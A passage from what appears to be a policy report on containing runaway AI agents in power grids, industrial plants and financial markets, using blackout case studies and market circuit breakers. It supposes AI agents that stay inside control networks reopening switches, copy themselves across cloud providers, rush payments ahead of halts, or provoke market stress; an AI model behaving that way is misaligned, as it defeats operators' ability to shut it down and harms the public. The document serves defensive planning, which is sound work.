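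Joseph Blount, then the company's chief executive, told the US Senate that staff had stopped the pipeline to keep the malware from reaching its controls. CNN reported another reason, that the company could not have billed its customers properly. The company found no evidence that the attackers had reached the operational technology. So most of the public harm came from the precautionary shutdown, which might have been unnecessary if staff had trusted the boundary protecting the operational technology and had another way to record deliveries.

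Control systems often rely on office networks for logins, accurate time, backups or translating machine names into addresses, and these dependencies are harder to see than billing. If operators cut the link in an emergency without knowing about them, they may cause the outage they wanted to prevent. The Australian agency wants operators to map each connection beforehand, with its owner and purpose, and then move whatever the vital systems need to the protected side.

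It also describes a plan for an invented electricity transmission company, which cuts connections in five steps:

1. End remote workers' access to the control systems.
2. End access from office computers on the company's own premises.
3. Cut every link between office and control systems.
4. Cut the less important links to neighbouring grid operators.
5. Isolate the control systems completely.

The company decides in advance what will trigger each step and keeps a paper copy of the plan. Testing one system at a time may miss a dependency that appears only when all are disconnected, so the agency recommends testing them together. This is expensive because staff must manually handle whatever normally passes between the two networks.

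### Air gaps and what crosses them

The Australian agency distinguishes physical separation, in which vital systems share no active equipment with other networks, from isolation, which is the ability to disconnect those systems and keep operating. A plant may have its own cables and switches but still be unable to run for a day without a supplier's engineers.

Even at a plant with no network connection, engineers bring in software updates on memory sticks and laptops, contractors replace parts, and staff carry production figures out. Plants usually check incoming media on a separate scanning computer. During a long isolation, this computer and the systems it protects may miss updates. The operator then has to choose between importing a patch that might carry something harmful and leaving a known weakness unpatched.

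An air gap reduces the routes into a plant but does not eliminate them. Stuxnet, a malicious program that became public in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection.

Distance also makes isolation harder, because a power company may have substations hundreds of kilometres apart, connected through a telephone company's network. If the power company can't lay its own cables, it can use dedicated devices to encrypt the traffic, which keeps others from reading or altering the messages. Encryption doesn't help if that network fails, so operators also need a way to run each site without the network.

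Australian authorities want operators of critical infrastructure to be able to isolate vital systems for three months while keeping critical services running. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began a similar programme in May 2026. Cybersecurity Dive quotes its advice to prepare for isolated operation "for weeks to months". *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the American programme is not binding, although regulators and courts may refer to it after an incident.

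These are targets, and the Australian agency concedes that some operators will struggle to reach complete isolation. Both programmes are mainly meant to defend against hostile states. If the uncontrolled AI is already inside the plant, cutting the outside links may leave it in charge of the equipment.

### How fast an island's frequency falls

In a power grid, supply has to match demand from moment to moment. Generators in an alternating-current grid turn in step, and their speed sets the grid's frequency, which is 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. When demand exceeds supply, the generators make up the difference from their energy of motion, so they slow down and the frequency falls.

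The inertia constant, H, measures how much energy of motion the grid has. It is the number of seconds for which that energy could supply the generators' full output. If S is the generating capacity, the stored energy is H × S. That energy varies with the square of the frequency, so a 1% fall in frequency releases about 2% of it. Setting the energy released each second equal to the missing power gives

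rate of fall = (lost power ÷ generating capacity) × nominal frequency ÷ (2 × H).

Suppose a region that imports 15% of its electricity separates from its neighbours. At 50 Hz, with H at 4 seconds, its frequency falls by 0.15 × 50 ÷ 8, or about 0.94 Hz a second, and reaches 49 Hz in just over a second. Other cases give different speeds:

| Share of supply lost | Inertia constant | Fall per second | Time to reach 49 Hz |
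|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 seconds | 0.31 Hz | 3.2 seconds |
| 15% | 6 seconds | 0.63 Hz | 1.6 seconds |
| 15% | 4 seconds | 0.94 Hz | 1.1 seconds |
| 15% | 2 seconds | 1.88 Hz | 0.5 seconds |
| 30% | 4 seconds | 1.88 Hz | 0.5 seconds |

The calculation covers the first moments after the split. Batteries can respond within a second, and power stations with spare capacity raise their output over several seconds. Motors also draw less power as they slow. A region with a small deficit may therefore never fall to 49 Hz. In a region that exports electricity, frequency rises when it separates, and some of its power stations must quickly reduce output.

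### Shedding load and starting again

If the frequency keeps falling, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which increases the power shortage. To prevent this, grid operators install relays that cut off groups of customers at set frequencies. In continental Europe, this automatic load shedding must begin by 49 Hz and cover about 45% of demand by 48 Hz.

Suppose that in the example above relays disconnect 5% of demand at each of 49.0, 48.8 and 48.6 Hz, and each disconnection takes 0.15 seconds. The first cut reduces the shortage to 10%, so the frequency falls more slowly. After the third cut, supply and demand match again. The frequency stops falling at about 48.55 Hz, roughly two seconds after the split, and 85% of demand still has power.

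Two seconds is too little time to choose which neighbourhoods to disconnect, so engineers and officials have to agree beforehand which circuits the relays will cut, which hospitals to exempt and which lines to open. Planners draw the boundary of each isolated area, or island, so that supply and demand inside it are close, because a group of towns with no power station would lose power as soon as it was cut off. These plans need updating as rooftop solar spreads, because a circuit with many panels may supply power to the grid at noon, and disconnecting it then would make the shortage worse.

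If the island collapses, operators need a black start. Most power stations need electricity for their own pumps and fans before they can generate any. A few, often hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with batteries or diesel engines, can start without outside power. Operators use them to energise a line, start a larger station and connect some customers. They repeat this until they have several small islands, which they match in frequency and voltage before joining them.

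The staff who carry out a black start have to add customers in small groups. Connecting a town that needs 50 megawatts (MW) to an island with 500 MW of generating capacity and the same inertia constant makes the frequency fall by about 0.6 Hz a second until the generators respond. If an AI system normally schedules the power stations, they need a method that works without it, and telephones with their own power supply.

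### The 2003 blackout in North America

On 14 August 2003 about 50 million people in Ontario and eight American states lost power. Most of what follows comes from the joint US–Canadian task force that investigated. At 14:14 the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stopped working, and the operators did not notice. Between 15:05 and 15:41 three of the company's high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected. Neighbouring companies phoned to report trouble, but the operators trusted their own screens, which showed no alarms.

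A fourth line disconnected at 16:05:57, after which the failure spread too fast for people to stop. More than 500 generating units shut down within minutes. The task force concluded that the operators might have averted the blackout by cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed.

So there was time to act for most of an hour, but the operators lacked a correct picture of the grid, and nobody outside the company stepped in to cut off its customers. A rule made beforehand, such as cutting demand after the loss of any two of those lines, would not have depended on the operators' understanding or on outside help.

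Most of New England and Canada's Maritime provinces kept their power because the lines to their west opened, separating them from the failing area, and their remaining power stations could meet most of the demand. Relays also cut off customers in New York and Ontario, but much of that area still had too little power and went dark. Some American customers had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rotating power cuts for more than a week.

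### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal was a different kind of failure from the frequency collapse in the example. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published an investigation by 49 experts in March 2026. Its presentation of the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), calls the blackout the first in Europe triggered by excessive voltage.

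| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Iberia loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The three losses add up to about 2,010 MW. EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, found that the system had plenty of inertia and enough reserve to cover a loss of 2,000 MW. That might have been nearly enough for a frequency problem, but here the voltage kept rising after each loss because the disconnected generators had been helping to hold it down. The rising voltage then caused more generators to disconnect to prevent damage.

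According to Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout*, the frequency kept falling to 48 Hz and triggered automatic load shedding. The relays worked as designed, but they were designed for a different failure, and the experts found that load shedding could not stop a blackout caused by overvoltage. Cutting off customers leaves the lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage further.

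The experts found no single cause. Earlier that day, grid operators had damped oscillations on the network, but their measures also raised the voltage, which at first stayed within limits. Spain controlled voltage partly with shunt reactors, devices that lower it and that staff switched by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, and staff could not connect the rest in time. Many renewable generators did not adjust to changes in voltage, and some conventional power stations gave less support than the rules required.

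Spain lost all 25,638 MW of its demand and Portugal all 5,900 MW of its own, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. France had only a brief disruption near the border, and the rest of Europe had none. The blackout spread no further because the lines at the boundary opened automatically within four seconds of the third loss of generation.

The same links to France and Morocco then helped restore power, as did hydroelectric plants, according to ENTSO-E's *Grid incident in the power systems of Spain and Portugal* (2025). By 15:30 Spain had eight black-start islands running, although Power Peak Digest reports that some first attempts failed and certain lines kept disconnecting. Portugal restarted from two stations and supplied hospitals, water and transport first, according to Enlit World. Portugal's transmission network was restored after about 12 hours and Spain's after about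 16.

Reconnecting a grid helps once the fault is over. If the fault had still been active, for example in AI agents that controlled Spanish power stations, French operators would have had to decide whether to send electricity into a grid that might disturb their own again. They could have limited the risk by sending power only to islands, or separate sections of the grid, that Spanish engineers ran without those agents.

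### The Baltic states' planned separation

The Baltic states provide the best recent example of planned islanding. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had relied on the Russian system to control their grid frequency. In July 2024 their grid operators gave notice that they would not extend the arrangement beyond 7 February 2025, according to the Council of the EU (2025). They disconnected at 09:09 on 8 February and ran the three countries as an island during tests. According to Modern Power Systems, the countries joined the continental European grid at 14:05 on 9 February, about 29 hours later.

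Consumers noticed nothing, according to the Council. The grid operators had spent years preparing and building what an isolated grid lacks. Latvia's Ministry of Climate and Energy lists more than 500 km of new or rebuilt lines, large batteries, and synchronous compensators (spinning machines that add inertia without burning fuel). The Estonian Competition Authority's *Synchronisation of the Baltic States’ electricity system with continental Europe* puts the investment by the Baltic countries and Poland at about 1.6 billion euros.

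Much of that money bought a permanent connection to Europe, so the total overstates the cost of operating alone for one day. But the operators also chose the date, knew their control systems worked, and had a second grid to join. A region that separates because its AI agents are failing would have none of these advantages.

Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, lost its connection at the same time and has run as an isolated grid since. It had almost no power stations until 2005. After Russia built four more between 2016 and 2020, it could generate about 2,000 MW, double its demand, according to *Baltic States Synchronise Electricity Grids with the EU*, an analysis by the Polish research institute PISM. A grid can therefore stay isolated indefinitely if somebody has paid for large spare capacity and fuel keeps arriving.

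### How much AI already runs

None of these failures involved AI agents in control. Few public figures show how many grid and plant operators have handed control to AI. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from six other countries, describes where companies typically use AI.

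| Part of the company | Typical or possible use of AI |
|---|---|
| Sensors and motors | Supply data for training models |
| Local controllers | Small trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| Control rooms | Models that warn of failing equipment and recommend actions |
| Business offices | Language models and agents that improve workflows and analyse data |

In most of these uses AI predicts or advises, and people or conventional automation act. Some plants have let AI control equipment directly. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR announced that an AI system had controlled a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. Owners of large batteries also use software that decides when to buy and sell electricity, an arrangement closer to the invented regional grid. CISA and its partners expect suppliers to sell more devices with AI that can modify controls.

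Surveys of business in general show that companies are adopting AI agents faster than they are developing oversight for them. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which almost a quarter of firms already using AI used agents at least moderately, while one in five reported mature governance for them. Those firms come from many industries, and a power company is likely to be more cautious about letting agents operate its switches than an insurer is about letting them handle its email.

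The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, because the models may invent plausible but false information. They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They also advise operators to set thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional automation or manual operation, and to sign contracts that let them switch off a supplier's AI features.

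Human approval suits slower decisions, such as which power stations to run tomorrow. Actions that must happen within a second need conventional automation with a fixed rule, which engineers can test in advance.

### When the AI is inside the boundary

In the hypothetical regional grid, the five-step plan would isolate the operator's control room but not the agents causing the swings, because they run in suppliers' data centres and send instructions directly to batteries and factories. The operator needs isolation points between the suppliers and that equipment, and contracts that let it use them.

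Cutting off every supplier's instructions at once could also disturb the grid, because equipment that jumps to a new setting can disturb it almost as much as a switching operation. The Iberian investigators saw rapid voltage changes when generators with no limit on their speed of adjustment changed output. It would be safer for each battery or power station to hold its last output briefly, then move gradually to a fixed local rule. One such rule, droop control, raises output in proportion to any fall in frequency. It needs no network connection because each machine can measure the frequency itself.

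The operator should keep the power lines to neighbouring regions connected while this happens, unless the swings threaten to spread. If the region were cut off with the faulty agents still running, it would have fewer generators to absorb each swing.

If an AI system runs on computers inside a plant, disconnecting the plant from the internet may not affect the system. Staff would have to isolate those computers from the equipment, and rebuild the controllers if the system had altered them. The Australian agency therefore pairs isolation with the ability to rebuild vital systems from tested copies stored offline. Gruetzemacher wants people to be able to shut down all large-scale energy facilities physically, in a way no computer can block, and wants two people present to restart them. This would certainly stop an uncontrolled plant, but it is a poor remedy for a region that needs the electricity,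 so it should come after local manual operation.

Some AI features will stop working as soon as operators cut the outside links, because the devices need the supplier's cloud. Operators planning for three months of isolation therefore have to plan to do without those features for that long.

### Ukraine in 2015 and the people who know the controls

Manual operation restored power after the best-known attack on a grid. On 23 December 2015, intruders whom several governments later linked to the Russian military took over the control systems of three Ukrainian power companies. They opened switches at about 30 substations while operators watched on their screens, cutting off about 225,000 customers. They also destroyed software in the devices that connected the control rooms to the substations.

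Staff drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, and power was back within about six hours. Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in 2016 that the control centres were still not fully working more than two months later, and that workers had to operate some switches manually. Many American grid control systems have no manual backup, she wrote, so recovering from a similar attack in the United States could take longer.

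The case resembles an adversarial loss of control, but the attackers were people, the disruption lasted one evening, and the grid's equipment was old enough to be operated by hand. An AI system that stayed in the control network could keep reopening switches as long as the switches accepted remote commands, so staff would also need to disconnect the remote controls at each site.

Manual operation can restore supply in an emergency, but it is very expensive to sustain across a large network because it takes many people. If a company has 300 substations and 20 crews, and each visit takes half an hour including travel, visiting every substation once takes 7.5 hours. Keeping one person at each substation around the clock takes more than 1,200 employees, because a week has 168 hours and a person works about 40.

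To keep staff from losing their manual skills, CISA and its partners suggest training them to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration or voltage readings. This exercises their judgement, but an operator who only checks recommendations may never have balanced a grid alone. A better test is to have staff regularly work a shift running part of the system without AI, while engineers stand by. Pilots do something similar in simulators, which are cheaper and safer but reproduce only the failures their designers thought of.

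Experience of manual operation also disappears as staff retire, so an operator that has used AI for fifteen years is likely to have fewer people with that experience than one that has used it for two. An operator should know how many of its current staff have run the system manually, and for how long. If the number is falling towards what one shift needs, the operator is losing its ability to isolate the AI, even if every technical test succeeds.

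### One model across many operators

The same flaw can already disable equipment in many parts of a grid at once. On 16 August 2016 a wildfire in California caused short circuits on power lines, and about 1,200 MW of solar generation stopped. The North American grid reliability authority, NERC, found that many of the solar plants' inverters, which convert their output for the grid, had misread the disturbance as a dangerous fall in frequency. The plants were in different places and nothing had spread between them, but their inverters had the same flaw in how they measured frequency.

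If many owners used the same AI model to run their equipment, it could fail in the same way everywhere at once, as CrowdStrike's faulty file did. Segmentation and islanding would not stop this kind of failure.

Grid operators already keep enough reserve to cover the sudden loss of the largest power station, or group of stations, that a single event could disconnect. They could extend this rule to AI by counting all the equipment that one model controls as a single station. Before the Iberian blackout, Spain had demand of about 28,000 MW and reserve for a loss of 2,000 MW, according to EPRI. Under the extended rule, no model could have controlled more than about 7% of supply. In the earlier example, the sudden failure of a model controlling 30% of supply would make the frequency fall by 1.88 Hz a second.

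The limit would require operators to buy from several suppliers, train staff on different systems and perhaps accept a weaker model for some equipment. It also works only if the suppliers' models have different origins. Reserve covers only lost power, so a shared fault that raised the voltage would need other protection, as Spain discovered.

### Which sectors can be isolated, and for how long

How long a sector can stay isolated depends on what it must bring in from outside. The durations below are rough estimates for prepared operators. An unprepared company may last only hours in any of these cases.

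| Sector and connection | Likely endurance | What runs out or fails first |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid, data links cut | Weeks, with months as the official target | Staff, spare parts, coordination with neighbours |
| Power grid, power lines cut | Hours to days for most regions; no fixed limit with ample generation | Reserve and fuel |
| Water supply, data links cut | Days to weeks | Treatment chemicals, staff to work valves |
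| Fuel pipelines, data links cut | Days | Records of deliveries, coordination with terminals |
| Hospitals, data links cut | Hours to days before care suffers badly | Access to records and test results, medicine deliveries |
| Air traffic control | Not at all while aircraft keep flying normally | Flight data from neighbouring areas |
| Telephone networks, cloud computing and payments | Not at all as a whole | The connection itself, which is the service |

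The sectors also depend on one another. A water company that can run its pumps by hand for a month still has to stop pumping if the electricity fails and its generators run out of fuel. During the same crisis, all operators would ask the same few suppliers for diesel, chemicals and engineers. The estimates are therefore more reliable for one isolated sector than for several at once.

An operator that can run alone may also wait too long to reconnect. While it is isolated, its software becomes outdated, it knows less about what is happening outside, and its tired staff make more mistakes. Reconnecting requires its own checks, but an isolation plan should at least set a date on which managers must justify staying isolated.

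For sectors that cannot be isolated, the Australian agency recommends stronger protection at the boundary and the ability to rebuild systems quickly. A telephone company can still isolate some of its systems, such as the computers that configure its network, and stop AI agents from changing them. Air traffic controllers can reduce flights to the number staff can handle without the failing system. Payment firms can delay transfers above a certain size. People in these sectors have to contain a loss of control by slowing the service, because cutting it off would cause the damage they are trying to prevent.

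## Halting markets when automated systems malfunction

A stock exchange, unlike a power grid, can close for fifteen minutes without endangering anyone. Investors cannot trade during the halt, but the companies whose shares they own keep operating. Exchanges can therefore halt all trading automatically at a published threshold and resume it on a schedule. Gruetzemacher recommends such halts for accidental losses of control and compares runaway chain reactions between AI agents to flash crashes, in which prices collapse and recover within minutes. Automated trading has failed often enough to test this comparison.

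### Market-wide halts, price bands and kill switches

The American market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all shares when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls a set percentage below its previous close. If the index closed at 7,000, the next day's thresholds would be:

| Fall | Index level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 6,510 | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
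| 13% | 6,090 | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 20% | 5,600 | Trading ends for the day, whatever the time |

Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day. After a halt at 6,510, the index could recover to 6,900 and fall back to 6,510 without triggering another. The exchanges also measure every fall from the previous day's close, according to the NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024). So four daily falls of 6% would take the index from 7,000 to about 5,465 without a halt.

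Price bands apply to one share at a time. For most large companies, nobody can trade a share at a price more than 5% above or below its average over the preceding five minutes. The bands are wider for smaller companies. When the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

A kill switch stops one trading firm's orders. A 2010 rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Exchanges can halt a market without knowing who caused the trouble, but a firm must either recognise that its own system is at fault or set a limit that takes effect automatically.

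### From the 1987 crash to today's thresholds

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6%. Many large investors were using computer-calculated strategies that sold more as prices fell, so each fall led to further sales. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady found that overloaded markets had in effect halted at random. It recommended replacing these "circuit breakers of chaos and system failure" with coordinated halts planned in advance.

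Exchanges then spent 24 years looking for the right thresholds. The NYSE told the story in a filing that the regulator published as the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021):

| Rules from | Thresholds, as a fall in the index | What exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points on the Dow, then 12% and 19% | The index rose, so the same number of points became a much smaller fall |
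| 1997 | 350 and 550 points, then 5.4% and 8.5% | Halts on 27 October 1997 closed the market after a fall of about 7% |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% | The flash crash of 2010 stopped at about 9% |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% on the S&P 500 | Four halts in March 2020, after which exchanges kept the thresholds |

The 1997 halts suggest that a low threshold can do harm. Trading stopped at 2:36 p.m., with the Dow down 4.54%, and resumed half an hour later. The index then lost another 200 points in 24 minutes, and a second halt closed the market for the day. SEC staff noted that the Dow had fallen by at least 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they saw little sign that buyers had run out. The prospect of an early close may have encouraged people to sell while they could.

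### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

A fund company used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the joint report by the SEC and the American futures regulator, the program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly traded them among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

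The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased and prices stabilised, according to the regulators' report quoted in Drum (2010). The program kept selling until 2:51 while prices rose. The pause interrupted the traders' reactions to one another and gave buyers time to return, before anyone had diagnosed the cause or switched anything off.

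The pause covered one contract in Chicago. In New York, the Dow fell about 9% within 13 minutes, just short of the 10% fall that would then have halted the market, so share trading continued. About one security in seven fell more than 10% from its price at 2:40, and some traded at a penny. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in falling shares under its own rules, which other exchanges did not follow. Euromoney's *FX comment* reported the regulators' early hypothesis that this mismatch had made the fall worse.

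The SEC responded in June by approving a single rule for every exchange. Any share that moved 10% within five minutes would stop trading everywhere for five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Price bands later replaced that rule. The pause in Chicago had lasted five seconds, which is long enough to break a loop between programs but not long enough for people to read the news. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an advisory committee thought this pause had worked well but might be too short if important news were moving the market.

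### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Market-wide halts did not help on 1 August 2012, when a software malfunction ruined the broker Knight Capital, because the S&P 500 barely moved. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. In the days before, a technician had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a now-abandoned function, and on the eighth server the setting still switched that function on. The function no longer counted completed trades correctly, so the server kept sending orders for trades that were already complete.

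The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight's server made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

Staff had received 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed those messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. While searching for the fault, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and this activated the old function there too.

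Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the surplus trades. The limit could have saved the firm, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. Instead, Knight relied on people to notice the problem on a screen that did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so they would have passed the limit within the first second.

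If an automatic switch had then taken ten seconds to act, the positions would have stopped growing at about $27 million. Knight actually lost about 7% of the value of its positions, and at that rate it would have lost roughly $2 million. The cap might also have stopped Knight's normal business at times, because the account briefly held ordinary positions.

Knight also lacked a simpler control, a comparison of the orders leaving its servers with the orders coming in. A similar check would suit AI agents, since a firm can count how many payments, emails or new machines each human request produces without understanding why the agent produced them. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the 2010 rule (SEC, 2013). By then the firm had been rescued and had gone through a merger.

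### Halts that made matters worse

Price bands also performed badly on the morning of 24 August 2015, when the S&P 500 fell about 5% within minutes of opening. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* cites a study in which SEC staff counted 1,278 trading halts. Of these, 1,058 affected just 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade like those of a company.

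Such a fund normally trades close to the value of the shares it holds, because traders profit from any gap between the two. That morning, safeguards at the New York Stock Exchange had delayed the opening of nearly half the shares the funds held. Traders could not work out what the funds were worth, so many stayed away and fund prices plunged. About 80% of exchange-traded products were never halted, which suggests that the trouble depended on what a product held and who was willing to trade it. Afterwards, the publisher of the S&P 500 began calculating the index from prices on all exchanges, and the exchanges changed their reopening auctions, which collect orders during a pause and match them at one price.

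China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January. On 7 January, trading resumed for only about two minutes after the first halt, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the breaker that night.

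The Chinese thresholds were so close together that anyone who still held shares after the first halt had good reason to sell before a second halt prevented it. In 2016 an SEC advisory subcommittee cited signs that selling in China had sped up as the market's fall neared 7%. It recommended moving America's first threshold back to 10%, but the exchanges did not do so.

### The four halts of March 2020

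The American breaker got its main test as the COVID-19 pandemic spread:

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halts worked mechanically. On each day, staff from the exchanges, regulators and clearing houses were on a shared call before the index had fallen 7%. Trading stopped in more than 9,000 securities and about 900,000 series of options. The Chicago futures exchange had to halt trading manually, about a minute later, and some 4,400 contracts were traded in those gaps. Every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

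A working group of exchanges and industry advisers concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. Second-to-second price swings subsided after each reopening, and in most groups of shares, rising prices triggered more of the later single-share pauses than falling prices did. But the exchanges were judging their own rule, and nobody can know how prices would have moved without it. The index also closed below the 7% threshold on three of the four days. Its strong rises that month followed action by the Federal Reserve and the government at least as closely as they followed the halts.

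### Do halts calm markets or speed up selling?

A circuit breaker can push prices toward the threshold that triggers it, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare a market with and without a breaker, as MIT Sloan explains. Investors in the model disagree about the future, and optimists borrow money to buy shares from pessimists. Because the optimists can't adjust their holdings during a halt, they sell shares beforehand to reduce their borrowing, which pushes the price down. Volatility rises sharply near the threshold, making a halt more likely. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in market data.

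The working group found no magnet effect in March 2020, because the index fell further after each halt, which suggested that prices had settled at a level unrelated to the threshold. That argument is weak, because the magnet effect concerns how fast prices fall as they approach a threshold, not where they settle afterwards. On three of the four days, the market had been open for less than six minutes before the halt, and on one of those for about a second, so there was little trading to study. Better evidence against the effect comes from 11 March, when the index fell 6.07% and then turned back without reaching the threshold.

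Evidence on trading halts is thin because large market falls are rare. Between 1962 and 2021, the S&P 500 fell 7% or more below its previous close on only 16 days, and the market-wide circuit breaker had stopped trading on five days since its creation. Much of the research therefore relies on theory. The results are mixed, according to a review by the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy. In most models, any halt does harm by making prices slower to reflect what people know, although price limits help in some models.

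Circuit breakers can be designed to reduce this effect. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, another theoretical paper, also finds that a threshold attracts the price, but less so if the halt depends on how volatile the price is rather than how far it has fallen. Wider gaps between thresholds probably help too, as China's experience suggests.

A similar rush could occur among AI agents without hostile intent. Suppose a bank stops all agent payments once they reach $100 million in an hour, and the agents know it. Agents with invoices due that day would have reason to pay them early as the total neared $90 million. A rule that gradually slowed every agent's payments would give them less reason to rush than a sudden stop.

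### Halting AI agents across many firms

A market halt works under conditions that other industries may not meet. Every venue has to follow the same rules, or orders move to the one that stays open. The warning sign has to arrive within seconds, as an index does. The pause has to be cheap, and people have to return with better information than they had when it began, which many fund traders in August 2015 did not. The comparison with three other industries is uneven:

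| Condition | Payments | Cloud services | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rules | Within each payment system, but a firm can use several | Each provider sets its own | Separate contracts between firms |
| Signal in seconds | Yes, if banks know what to count | Yes for new machines, less so for what they do | Seldom; errors appear after hours or days |
| Cheap pause | For minutes or a few hours | If it affects only new machines | For most goods, but not medicines or fresh food |
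| Better information afterwards | The payer can confirm a payment | The customer can confirm who started a machine | Staff can recount stock, slowly |

Payment systems are the closest parallel to a stock market, but it is harder to choose the signal that should trigger a halt. Suppose 500 companies use accounting agents that run on the same model, and after an update each agent pays 200 invoices of $5,000 a second time. The duplicate payments total $500 million, which is less than 0.2% of the volume in a system that moves $300 billion a day and well within ordinary variation. A halt based on total volume would not trigger, but a check for repeated payments to the same recipient could catch the error at once.

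Delays can also be better than halts. According to Indian Grapevine's *RBI proposes lagged credit for push payments, kill switch*, India's central bank has proposed delaying some transfers before they reach the recipient and adding a kill switch for digital payments. The proposal is aimed at fraud, but a delay would also give a company time to cancel what its agent had sent. Stopping payments completely would cost far more, as American hospitals found when Change Healthcare's payments failed.

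In cloud computing, a provider could stop an account from renting new machines while leaving its existing ones running. This would slow self-copying agents and would do little harm to a hospital's records system. But the agents could keep copying themselves at another provider, because cloud companies have no common threshold for imposing such a limit and no equivalent of the call that exchange staff joined in March 2020. Such a call would cost very little to set up.

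Logistics meets the fewest conditions for a halt. A ship at sea cannot pause, no single organisation sees all the orders, and a warehouse may discover a mistake only when the goods arrive. The useful safeguard here is an automatic limit inside each firm on what its purchasing agents may order, the kind of control Knight lacked.

The data that triggers a halt also needs protection. The S&P 500's publisher calculates the index separately in three data centres, but the exchanges described it as a single point of failure because no independent organisation calculated a backup. If AI agents could alter the trigger data, a halt would be useless against them and probably unreliable even in an accident.

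### What regulators and banks have done about AI

Financial regulators have mostly added switches that stop individual firms or algorithms. In February 2025 India's securities regulator told exchanges to tag orders from retail investors' trading algorithms with an identifier, so that the exchanges could stop a single algorithm. The tags solve a problem that Knight's staff had when they could not quickly tell where their unwanted trades came from.

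The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that if many firms relied on a few similar models, they might take the same positions and sell at the same time. It also warned that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. A kill switch at one firm would do little to stop many firms selling at once, and the firm's staff might not notice that its own model was adding to market stress.

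The Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), a draft for public comment, calls for banks and other lenders to have both a kill switch and fallbacks, such as manual work or a substitute model. Fallbacks matter because staff will hesitate to stop a system if they have no other way to serve customers. Under the draft, lenders should also consider the risks of relying on a few model providers and of model behaviour changing when a provider updates its model. People who oversee models should be competent to challenge them, and the draft mentions fatigue and excessive trust in automation as dangers.

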